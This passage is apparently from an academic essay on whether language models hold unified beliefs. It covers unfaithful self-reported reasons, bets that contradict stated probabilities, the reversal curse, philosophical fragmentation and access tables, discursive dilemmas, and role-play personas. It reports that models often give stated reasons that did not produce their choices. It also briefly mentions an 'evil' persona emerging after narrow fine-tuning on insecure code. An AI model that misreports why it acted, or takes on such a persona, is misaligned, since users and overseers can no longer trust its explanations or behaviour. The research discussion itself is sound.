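Models report their reasons less reliably than their probabilities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two options such as drugs or policies. Each option was rated low, medium or high on each of four attributes, and neither was better on all four. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most to their choice.

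The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, A gains 1.2 and B gains 1.6. With the other attributes equal, the predicted choice is B, mainly because of safety.

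These predictions matched 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated main reason only 61.0 per cent of the time. This gap exaggerates how badly the models reported their reasons. Freedman and Toni used the main reason for the *predicted* choice, so when the prediction was wrong, a model that gave a good reason for its actual choice still counted as mistaken. If we assume that every wrong prediction led to a mismatch, the named attribute matched about three-quarters of the time when the prediction was right.

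Some of the remaining mismatches were close calls. The named attribute differed from the main reason for the model's actual choice in 42.0 per cent of cases where the top two reasons were closest in strength, but in only 11.0 per cent where they were furthest apart.

The models still gave some wrong reasons for their choices. In 314 cases where the attribute a model named differed from the estimated one, the researchers removed the information about one or the other. Removing the estimated attribute changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the named one. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models often chose differently when given the same problem again or in another order.

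These results are weak evidence against a unified knower, because someone can know all the facts about two drugs and still misjudge why she prefers one of them. They do count against treating a model's own explanation as good evidence of what produced its answer, since the reason it gives for choosing a drug, such as safety, may not be what produced the choice.

### Bets that contradict stated probabilities

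Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found a much wider gap between the probabilities models state and the bets they make. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of events in 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then asked the models to bet on the same events at odds set by the site's forecast.

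One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Metaculus put the probability at 45.4 per cent. A model that put it at 60 per cent should bet on yes at those odds. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.6 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454), or about 27 per cent of it.

The researchers checked whether each model at least bet on the right side, given its own stated probability. No model did so more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the wrong side. When the probability was obvious, as with a fair coin offered at odds that implied a 25 or 75 per cent chance of heads, all the models but Gemma 2 always chose the right side. The models also bet on much the same sides whether the goal was to maximise their expected money or its logarithm. Pal and colleagues conclude that the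 models' bets were consistent with each other but not with their beliefs.

We would expect this from a fragmented knower that uses different information when forecasting and when betting, but the design allows other explanations. The Metaculus forecast, which is itself evidence, appeared only in the betting prompt. After seeing it, a sensible forecaster who started at 60 per cent might move towards 45.4 per cent but would have no reason to move past that figure. The forecast can therefore explain bets that are too small more easily than bets on the wrong side.

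Random variation could explain some of the wrong-side bets. If a model's probability is close to the forecast, a small change in its estimate will switch the side it should bet on. But random variation alone would not lead a model to choose the wrong side more than half the time. That requires a systematic bias, and the published sample of the betting prompt suggests a possible source. Its only worked example is a bet on yes, whereas the coin prompt gives one example for each side. A model that copied the example would bet consistently, but its bets would have little to do with its forecasts. An experimenter could check for this by changing the example to a bet on no.

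In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and measured whether the models were more likely to stand by answers they were more confident in. The test included questions from SimpleQA, which models must answer using facts stored in their weights. For the four commercial models, confidence correlated strongly with standing firm, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.96. For Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.64 when the researchers measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, but −0.89 when they used the probability the model gave to its answer being true. A single latent belief could not easily account for both results, though Llama got only 9 per cent of these questions right, so most of its answers were probably guesses.

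Smolin and Wilder's more favourable results may be due to the newer models they tested. They also asked for written reasoning before every answer and gave the model the same evidence whether it was reporting a probability or making a decision. We can't tell which of these features mattered most without changing them one at a time.

### A unified knower or a coherent judge?

In Smolin and Wilder's kidney task, every prompt included the patient's whole profile. The model presumably had no stored belief about whether the patient was ill, so it had to work out each answer from the profile. Its answers could agree simply because it applied the same method to the same text.

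In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases from which the correct probability could be calculated. They asked separately for the probability and for decisions at nine thresholds. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors on either task. The correct probability for each problem would therefore predict all of the model's answers to it perfectly, but any system that solved the problem from scratch each time would produce the same pattern.

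The training experiments suggest that probabilities and decisions can come from separate computations. Rewarding models for good decisions improved their decisions without a corresponding improvement in the probabilities they reported, and rewarding accurate probabilities did not necessarily improve decisions. If both answers came from one state, making that state more accurate should have improved both. This evidence is not conclusive, because training may change how a model uses a state without changing the state itself.

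The kidney task does require some knowledge from the weights, such as the fact that the risk of disease rises with age. A model that used this knowledge when deciding on screening but not when betting would have scored poorly. The high scores therefore suggest that capable models apply general medical knowledge consistently across decisions. But every prompt gave the model the same profile and named the same disease, so the experiment did not test whether the model could recall that knowledge from different cues.

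In the reversal experiments, GPT-3 could reverse nearly every invented fact stated in its prompt but almost none that it had only in its weights. A model can therefore perform well with evidence in its prompt even if its stored knowledge is fragmented. Smolin and Wilder's results support the narrower claim that capable models judge coherently, reaching much the same estimate each time they read the same evidence and applying that estimate to different decisions.

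Even this description needs checking, for the same reason that Aenugu and Huber were cautious about averages in human recall. The latent number may mainly describe how ill the patient looks. An elderly patient with diabetes and heart disease is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 30-year-old, and any system that notices this will rank the two correctly on most of the prompts. An experimenter could check this by using the number estimated from one model to predict another model's answers. If it predicted them as well as it predicted the first model's answers, it would describe the patient more than either model. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with branching reasoning suggests that the number reflects more than the case alone, since answers that followed the same written reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same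 case.

Evidence from inside the models could help show whether the answers share a common source. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) used probes to find directions in a model's internal activity that tracked truth. Changing the activity along these directions reliably changed the behaviour of large models, although the representations were only moderately coherent. If such a change shifted a model's answers to all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts together, that would be better evidence of a shared state than agreement between the answers alone.

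Smolin and Wilder's method could also test recall. An experimenter could ask many questions, including reversed and negated ones, about each of several hundred stored facts and check whether one number per fact predicted the answers. She would have to examine α as well as the accuracy of the predictions. If a model failed every reversed question, as the fine-tuned GPT-3 models nearly did, the formula could fit its answers with a very low α for those questions. The formula would then predict every failure correctly, even though the model could recall the facts in only one direction.

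## Knowledge that depends on how it is asked for

If GPT-4 can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, we can't account for both answers by saying simply that it knows, or doesn't know, that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother. Philosophers encountered the same problem in people long before language models existed. Some concluded that a complete description of what someone believes must include when she can use each belief.

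We need this kind of description for a fragmented knower, whose information is available for some questions or tasks but not others. However, we could invent a new fragment to explain every awkward answer, so the idea of fragmentation needs limits.

### One person with two maps

The best-known example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railroad at least 50 degrees apart, too far to be roughly parallel. According to Lewis, he never believed all three things together, because his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. The belief about the street's direction was in one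 fragment, the belief about the railroad's direction was in another, and the belief that they were parallel was in both. Once the fragments came together, he immediately changed his mind and concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan explains why a description of Lewis has to say more than that his beliefs were inconsistent. He imagines Lewis on Nassau Street, pointing north at right angles to the street, and then on the train, pointing north along the track. Each time, Lewis acts like someone with a consistent but wrong map. He never acts as if he thinks Princeton has an impossible layout, and it is hard to imagine what that would involve. Frank Ramsey had described belief as a map by which we steer, and Egan therefore adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's suggestion to replace the map with an atlas. A full description of a person has to include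 which page she uses when, since someone else could have the same two maps and use each in the situation where she uses the other.

Which beliefs a person draws on can depend on the task as well as the place. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of fragmentation, about a shrewd chess player who cannot put his strategy into words. The player is an expert at the board but gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

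Fragments don't have to conflict; often one just contains information that another lacks. In Egan's example, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she answers "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information, but she can use it only to answer the second.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn this idea into a method. They begin with the reverse phone book, which hackers prized in the early 1980s because it listed people by number instead of by name. It contained the same entries as the ordinary book, but a hacker who had only a number could find the name at once instead of searching hundreds of pages.

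Human memory can have the same limitation. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". The answer is "dreamt", which most people who have to think about the puzzle already know how to spell. If someone had told them the answer beforehand, they might have replied that they already knew it. Elga and Rayo conclude that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose.

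An access table records such differences. Each row pairs a situation that calls for information, such as a type of question, with the information the person can immediately use in it. In one of their examples, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden. Given her name, he can say at once that she lives in apartment 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, he groans and says he knows it, but he can't recall her name. We predict what Jack will do by combining the relevant row with what he wants. We therefore expect him to deliver a letter addressed to her, but not to greet her by name through her door.

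A table can also describe people whose fragments conflict. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. If we call her unsure, we wrongly predict that she will hesitate. If we say that she believes both descriptions, we can't distinguish her from a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones to the artist. A table with one row for line-ups and another for sketches distinguishes the two witnesses.

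GPT-4's answers about Tom Cruise produce a table much like Jack's:

| Cue and request | Information available |
|---|---|
| Gives Tom Cruise's name and asks for his mother | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Gives Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name and asks for her son | Nothing relevant |

The table is based on only two answers, but it implies that GPT-4 should name the mother under any wording of the first question and fail under any wording of the second. It also implies that the second question should become easier as multiple choice, because the option "Tom Cruise" supplies the cue in the first row. Nobody seems to have published a multiple-choice test for this pair, but an improvement would match what Calderon and colleagues found for reversed questions in general.

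### Ignorance, slips and the word "knows"

A system ignorant of a fact would have nothing relevant in any row. Egan illustrates the difference with a story from a friend whose television went dark in a power cut. The friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead, and realised the mistake only when the computer would not turn on. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but did not use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

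Calderon and colleagues measured this distinction. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If the model usually succeeded at either task, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their ordinary questions correctly, two direct and two reversed. This second standard is strict, since a model that misses one of the four counts as not knowing the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

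When Gemini 3 Pro failed on obscure facts, it had usually encoded them but could not recall them. It had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the obscure ones.

Slips are random, unlike failures caused by fragmentation. If GPT-4's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son were a slip, GPT-4 would usually name him when asked again. If the cause is a missing entry, the same failure occurs every time, but only with the cues whose entry is missing.

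Fragmentation also differs from contextualism, a view about the word "knows". Contextualists hold that the standard a person must meet to count as knowing something depends on the speaker's situation. Alice might say during a quiz that Bob knows where Burundi is, but refuse to say so when planning an expensive trip on his advice, although nothing about Bob has changed. Fragmentation concerns what Bob himself can do with the information in each situation.

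Even with a complete access table, we have to decide when to say that someone knows or believes something. Lewis later suggested that a person knows something if any one of her compartments does. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for belief, though they find it tempting. They would attribute a belief to someone when her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with that belief. GPT-4 knows who Tom Cruise's mother is by Lewis's rule, but whether it has the corresponding belief by Elga and Rayo's depends on how much of the expected behaviour is missing.

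### Which failures are missing entries?

Reversal is the case that best fits an access table. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on invented facts. When given the item that came first in training, the models often correctly produced the one that followed it, but they almost never did the reverse. A table with one missing entry for each fact, always the entry for the item that came second in training, describes nearly all the failures on reversed questions.

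Changing the order of multiple-choice options usually has a different effect. Describing this effect with an access table would imply that a model loses its knowledge of a subject such as chemistry when the right answer moves from A to D. The margin model explains the same errors more simply, as a response bias. The exceptions are the few confident answers that changed when researchers rearranged the options.

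Rewording a question can change a model's answer because the new wording biases the model, or because the model hasn't linked what it knows to that wording. The chest X-ray model had a bias: it answered "no" more often when questions were worded formally. BERT-large may not have linked Adriaan Pauw to his birthplace through the phrase "is native to", or the phrase itself may have biased its answer towards Madagascar.

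Negation doesn't fit an access table well. Suppose a model has correctly named Madrid as the capital of Spain, and we want to fill in the row for "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the fact about Madrid is available there, a model trying to answer correctly should name another city. If nothing relevant is available, it should name a city more or less at random, and "Madrid" should be rare. Yet models often repeated their original answer. A model with nothing relevant available might still answer "Madrid" because it associates that name with the word "Spain", but then the association explains the answer without any help from the table.

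Models repeated their answer more often when they were more confident of it. If we instead wrote a false belief into the row, that Madrid is *not* the capital, we would have to suppose that the surer a model is about Madrid when answering one question, the surer it is of the opposite when answering the other. The experiments on what happens inside the models suggest, more simply, that the model retrieves the original answer and then fails to exclude it. The relevant information therefore affects the answer, making the wrong one more likely, whereas in Egan's power cut it played no part in the decision to go upstairs.

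### Reporting information and acting on it

Some differences between a model's answers depend on the task rather than the wording. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents that move around a simple environment with walls, a key and a door. At any point, the researchers could ask the model about the state in which it had made its decision, for example whether a wall was next to it or whether a particular move would hit one. In some cases, the model could report information relevant to its task that had not determined its action.

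Elga and Rayo use cyclists as an example of the opposite case. To turn right, a cyclist typically first steers slightly left. Every competent cyclist does this, but few can explain it, and most say the reverse when they describe how to ride.

The agents seem to have information available for reporting but not for acting. However, the researchers questioned the model in a separate run, and they warn that this may bring out information it had not used in the original decision. A question about a wall also directs the model's attention to the wall, so the model may work out the answer only when asked. Elga and Rayo would still count this as a difference in access, since information can be available even if nothing in the system represented it in advance. But the information was in the prompt, so these cases don't show that facts in the weights are available for one purpose and not another.

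An older study shows how easily the effect of a change in task can look like fragmentation. *Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) tested models with observations, such as a young amphibian living on land, that seemed to contradict general scientific facts. Google's Flan-T5-XXL preserved the general fact 83.1 per cent of the time when asked for the best explanation, usually by attributing the observation to a special circumstance, but only 7.1 per cent of the time when asked which of two statements to revise.

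The model may treat scientific facts as secure for one purpose and not for the other, but the second task is confusing, which could also explain the result. To protect the general fact, the model had to pick a different statement to revise, such as "There are no extraordinary predators driving the amphibians onto land." A model that overlooked the word "revised" and picked the more plausible statement would choose "Young amphibians live in water", and the scoring would count this as giving up the fact. The smallest Flan-T5 model also scored higher on the second task (81.3 per cent) than on the first (61.0), so the family shows no stable pattern that two fragments could explain.

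### Does the explanation fit anything?

If a model answers 20 wordings of a question in 20 unpredictable ways, someone can always claim that it has 20 fragments. Egan recognises this danger, as do Elga and Rayo, who warn that a table whose rows are too specific becomes "a mere listing" of what someone is disposed to do. They want the rows to be fine enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

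Suppose that ten of the 20 wordings give a name and ask for a description, and the other ten give the description and ask for the name. There are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible patterns of success and failure. A table with one row for each direction can match only four of these patterns, while a table with a row for every wording can match all of them, so no result could count against the larger table.

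Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that even two fragments would explain nothing. A defender might propose the law that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby can find no meaning for "active" except that the fragment is guiding your behaviour. The law then means only that you will be disposed to act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true.

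We could make the law informative by specifying when people retrieve particular beliefs. Someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". But Norby argues that once we know which cues work, we no longer need the fragments. He adds that cues generally work on individual memories, even within one memory system. A picture of an octopus can bring back what you know about octopuses without reminding you of anything about spiders. The boundaries between fragments would therefore not match any division that psychologists have found in memory.

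A defender could make the weaker claim that someone who believes a thing will act on it in *some* circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of people who don't believe it. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, even if you know the tooth isn't gold. Similarly, a chatbot asked to write as a flat-earther will write as if the earth were flat.

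Norby's argument damages Lewis's picture more than it damages access tables. Lewis thought of a fragment as a body of beliefs that come into use together, and he was inclined to include everything those beliefs imply. The reversal results show the same difference between two kinds of cue across all the invented facts, but no sign of such bodies of belief. An access table can describe this difference without any claim about how a mind or a model groups its beliefs.

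Norby could respond that the cues then provide the whole explanation. They provide most of it, but describing the entries as information also implies that the model can use them for different tasks. If the fact about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is available whenever Tom Cruise's name appears, the model should be able to use it to answer a question, finish a sentence or correct someone else's mistake. A list of cues and the words that follow them wouldn't imply this.

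### What would make it testable

An explanation in terms of fragments can be wrong, and so can be worth testing, if it meets four conditions:

1. The researcher names the cues before seeing the answers.
2. Answers stay the same, apart from slips and response biases, across all wordings that supply the same cue.
3. There are far fewer fragments than prompts.
4. When the separate pieces of information come together in one context, the system uses them together.

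The last condition gives a reason to speak of one fragmented knower instead of several unrelated sources. Lewis revised his beliefs about the layout of Princeton when he considered them together, but putting two guidebooks that contradict each other about Nassau Street on the same shelf would not correct either one.

#### Cues named in advance

Berglund and colleagues chose the order of the names and descriptions before training, so they could predict which questions would fail. Calderon and colleagues also fixed the direction of their questions in advance, and nearly all their models did worse on the reversed questions when answering without reasoning. The celebrity test is weaker in this respect, because the researchers could only guess which order was more common in GPT-4's training text.

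Researchers who reword questions have seldom predicted which wording will change the answer. They usually collect many paraphrases and report how often the answer changes. If they then assign a fragment to every paraphrase that failed, they are identifying the cue only after seeing the answer.

#### Stable answers within a cue

The invented facts that put the description first pass this test easily. When prompted in new wordings, the largest GPT-3 model still nearly always gave the right name for a description, but almost never gave the right description for a name. The results for facts that put the name first are harder to judge, because the scoring may have missed some correct descriptions.

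For facts from ordinary training, the evidence is less clear. Calderon and colleagues wrote two versions of each question, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural, and found no significant difference between them in 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall results, not the two answers about each fact. If models could recall a tenth of the facts only with the first wording and a different tenth only with the second, the overall results could be identical. Comparing the answers fact by fact in their data could settle this.

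If we treat all wordings that ask for the same named person's birthplace as one cue, BERT-large fails the test, because it often answered them differently. We could split these wordings into more cues, but each split makes the explanation harder to refute.

#### Few fragments, many prompts

Reversal needs only two rows per fact, and the same two kinds of cue apply to every fact. Smolin and Wilder's results also fit a small table, since adding a second latent belief for each case hardly improved their predictions. One row therefore seems nearly enough for judgements about evidence in the prompt, at least for capable models.

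We don't know how many rows the table would need to cover rewording. More than half of the facts that BERT-large could recall with at least one template were ones it failed to recall with another. This would be good evidence of fragments if the same few wordings failed for facts about most people and places. If the failing wordings differed for each fact, the table would be nearly as long as the list of answers.

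#### Using the pieces together

People often pass this test. In the experiment about whales, most of those who changed an answer after seeing all three together changed one that was causing the contradiction. For models, the evidence is indirect. They can reverse an invented fact when it is in the prompt, but then the experimenter has supplied the fact and the model does not have to retrieve it.

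Reasoning gives a model a chance to connect pieces of knowledge on its own. Calderon and colleagues studied facts that models could not recall without reasoning. In models built to reason at length, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of these facts when the model had encoded them, but at most 20 per cent when it had not. For GPT-5, reasoning added 19 percentage points to recall on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. Reasoning also made the answers of models built to reason at length more consistent on each question. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that reasoning helped only by making answers more varied, so that one of them was more likely to be right.

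These results suggest that the models already had the information and that reasoning let them reach it. They don't show a model bringing two conflicting fragments together. A more direct test would start with facts on which a model reliably gives one answer to one cue and a different answer to another. The experimenter would show the model both answers in a new conversation, without hinting which was right, then ask about the fact in new wordings. A model that settled on one answer and kept to it would be doing what Lewis did. The experimenter would also need to include false answers that the model had never given, to check that it wasn't choosing whichever answer looked more plausible.

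Even a model that passed would differ from Lewis, who kept his revised beliefs about Princeton. The model's weights remain the same after the conversation, so it may fail again when the next person asks about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

### Is it still a human analogy?

Jack has the same kind of one-way gap as GPT-4, and we still explain his answer about Beatrice Ogden's apartment by something he remembers. A defender of human-analogy explanations therefore has a good case for saying that GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother because it has that information available when it sees his name. Calderon and colleagues compare facts that models recall only after reasoning to names on the tip of one's tongue, though they don't claim that models remember things the way people do.

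Elga and Rayo also designed access tables to apply to very different minds. They imagine a bar whose customers belong to many alien species, and point out that two customers could have the same information available in the same situation even if their brains had nothing in common. If so, the differences between a transformer and a brain don't rule out using access tables to compare them.

But this makes the comparison easy to satisfy. A phone book also has an access table, since it can be searched by name but not by number, and nobody thinks it believes anything. Elga and Rayo avoid attributing beliefs to phone books by applying their predictions only to agents that use information to further their goals. For the human analogy to hold, then, a system must have a matching table and also use its information as a believer would. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models do this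 with evidence in the prompt, but reversal concerns facts in the weights.

The gaps also follow different patterns in people and models. Egan notes that people differ a great deal in which questions they can answer only by recognition. Jack can't recall one neighbour's name, but he may have no trouble with the others. The fine-tuned GPT-3 models failed on nearly every fact when tested in the order they had not been trained on. Jack also realises that the name is somewhere in his memory, which gives him a reason to keep trying. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model would need a similar ability in order to decide when to spend time on reasoning, and they regard this as a problem to be solved in future models.

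Human fragmentation can also be useful. It helps someone driving through Baltimore to have her knowledge of Baltimore ready and her knowledge of New Brunswick set aside, and Egan argues that keeping unreliable beliefs apart can stop them from spreading errors. The gaps in the reversal experiments follow the order of words in the training text, which has nothing to do with what would help the model answer a question. This weakens the analogy but doesn't destroy it, because some human gaps, such as being unable to think of "dreamt", are just as useless.

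Egan also asks how fragmented a system can become before we should stop describing it as a single thinking subject. He doesn't say where the limit is, but the number of rows in the access table gives a rough guide. If a few cues account for a model's answers about many facts, we can explain an answer by information the model has and use that information to predict other answers, as we do with Jack. If every wording needs its own row, the table only records which outputs follow which prompts, and calling the entries knowledge no longer helps us predict anything.

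## Whether the knower is the model, one conversation or a character

If Alice thinks that Canberra is Australia's capital and Bob thinks that Sydney is, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. A defender of human-analogy explanations can say the same about a language model's conflicting answers if they come from different knowers. The knower might be one conversation with the model or a character that the model plays, and two conversations or two characters could then disagree as Alice and Bob do. The knower might also be the trained model as a whole, which learned from a huge number of authors and could contradict itself as a committee sometimes does.

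This defence is as easy to abuse as the idea of fragments, because anyone could assign each awkward answer to a new knower. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a limit that the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman place on it. For an interpretationist, a good choice of bearer lets us predict behaviour from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. So a new bearer has to help us predict further answers, not just explain away the ones we already have.

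### A model trained on many authors

Suppose three authors write about a drug. Let *p* be "the drug lowers blood pressure" and *q* be "the drug prevents strokes".

| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but most accept *p*, most accept "if *p* then *q*", and most deny *q*, which follows from the other two. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma.

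Betz and Richardson (2022) suggest in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* that some contradictions in language models arise this way. Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, so its confidence in a sentence should roughly follow the share of authors who present it as true. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes the resulting views as based on "hearsay".

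To test the idea, Betz and Richardson invented a language in which every sentence can be read as comparing the heights of two of 200 people. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the people and wrote only sentences that agreed with it. The researchers trained a new model on each group's texts, then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word.

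They compared these probabilities with the authors' average vote, counting 1 for each author who agreed with a sentence, 0 for each who disagreed and 0.5 for each who had no view or could not express it. When more than two-thirds of the authors could express a view, the model's probability typically differed from this average by 10 to 15 percentage points. When none could, the average was 0.5 by definition, and the models' probabilities typically differed from it by 34 to 44 points. The models therefore gave fairly definite probabilities even for comparisons that no author had stated.

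The researchers then looked for contradictions in sets of three claims, such as "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A". Some models contradicted themselves in as many as a fifth of these sets. Models contradicted themselves more often when their authors' combined votes contained more contradictions, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson see no explanation for the models' contradictions other than these votes, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation between models.

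Their test also counts some coherent degrees of belief as contradictory. A set fails if its two lowest probabilities add up to more than one, as in their example of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. But one or two of the three claims must be true, so the laws of probability require only that the three numbers add up to at least one and at most two, and these add up to two.

The same is true of the three authors. Someone who thought each author equally likely to be right would have a credence of two-thirds in *p*, two-thirds in "if *p* then *q*" and one-third in *q*. These credences are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when she rounds each credence to yes or no. Like the questions about whales, the three claims also concern separate facts, so even a unified knower could contradict itself about them.

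### What self-training changed

Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts that started from sentences to which it assigned a high probability. They kept the texts that the model rated most highly, hid the words for "taller" and "shorter", and trained the same model to fill them in. Among models trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed widely and could express only some of their views, the share of contradictory sets fell from about 15 per cent to less than 4. Further training on the authors' own texts brought no comparable improvement.

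The researchers attribute the decline in contradictions to the models having learned to draw inferences. A model's text sometimes reached a conclusion the model had given a low probability, and training on that text raised the probability. Many models became less certain at first, but their views then grew more definite as the contradictions declined, so lower certainty alone does not explain the decline.

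Betz and Richardson's sequel, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), reports that self-training also made the models' degrees of belief more coherent and helped new evidence affect related beliefs. They conclude that the ordinary pre-trained models of the time were too inconsistent to count as believers, but that a suitably trained model could be one. After self-training, a model's views need not match those of any author or of the majority, so it is natural to attribute them to the model itself.

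It is unknown how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text. In Betz and Richardson's example, XLM-RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. This has the form of a discursive dilemma, but very few authors can have written that Paris is north of Warsaw. A vote produces contradictions only if the voters disagree, and most experiments on inconsistency use undisputed facts.

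A majority vote among authors also cannot explain why a model rejects both a claim and its denial. If every author is consistent and judges both, a majority against the claim is a majority for its denial. Majority views can contradict each other only across three or more related claims. Two paraphrases could still get different answers if different groups use them. If doctors write "pneumothorax" and patients write "collapsed lung", for example, each wording might elicit the views of the group that uses it. That would explain some effects of rewording, but not why a model's answer changes when a multiple-choice option moves from A to D.

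### Characters and the game of twenty questions

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character believes something without saying that the model does. The same model can play many characters, and the conversation so far may leave open which one it is playing.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it is thinking of an object without having chosen one. It makes each answer fit the previous ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates this last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

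Suppose three objects still fit, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a spoon, 0.3 to a fork and 0.2 to a key. Two runs of the final reply will name different objects 62 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²). A person who had chosen the spoon would name it both times. The character's answers are still consistent within each version of the conversation.

Facts are different because training favors one answer. If a user regenerates the answer to "What is the capital of Spain?", a capable model should say "Madrid" every time. The game shows that a model can talk as if it had made a choice when it has not, which differs from having two conflicting states about a fact.

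A model can also settle on something before writing it. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and the words that followed led up to "rabbit". If a model settled on an object in the same way during twenty questions, regenerating the last reply would seldom change the answer.

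### Do characters have their own beliefs?

An actor playing a flat-earther still knows that the earth is round. Conflicting answers from two characters therefore show a difference in knowledge only if the characters differ in what they take to be true, not just in what they say. The definition of a unified knower already excludes lines spoken in a role.

Beckmann and Butlin cite mixed evidence on this point. In one study, models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of truth stayed largely the same. In another, the internal direction that distinguished true claims from false ones depended on the persona the model had adopted. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that many roles are shallow, while a few personas are deeper. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions, with its own values and traits, that recurs across conversations. Examples include the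 helpful assistant and the "evil" persona that can appear when researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

Models seem to have few such personas. Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss, had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity. In Gemma 2 27B, just four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles like the usual assistant to fantastical ones. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three stable personas: the assistant, the evil persona, and one they call Aura, which claims to be conscious.

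If there are only a few personas, this explanation makes definite predictions, and most of the failures don't seem to fit them. A helpful assistant could be asked about either "cardiomegaly" or "a big heart", and changing the order of the options gives a model no obvious reason to change persona. An experimenter could measure where each wording puts the model on the assistant dimension, then hold that position fixed and see whether the contradictions disappear. Lu and colleagues similarly kept a model's activity close to the assistant end in a conversation that had gradually brought out Aura, and the model stopped behaving like Aura.

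### One conversation as the knower

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really has it. Congdon points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) that Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some.

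Chalmers rejects the model as the knower partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations and does not change during a conversation. A conversation, however, can acquire information of its own. If a user mentions that she has moved to Perth, the model can use this later in the same chat, but not in a stranger's.

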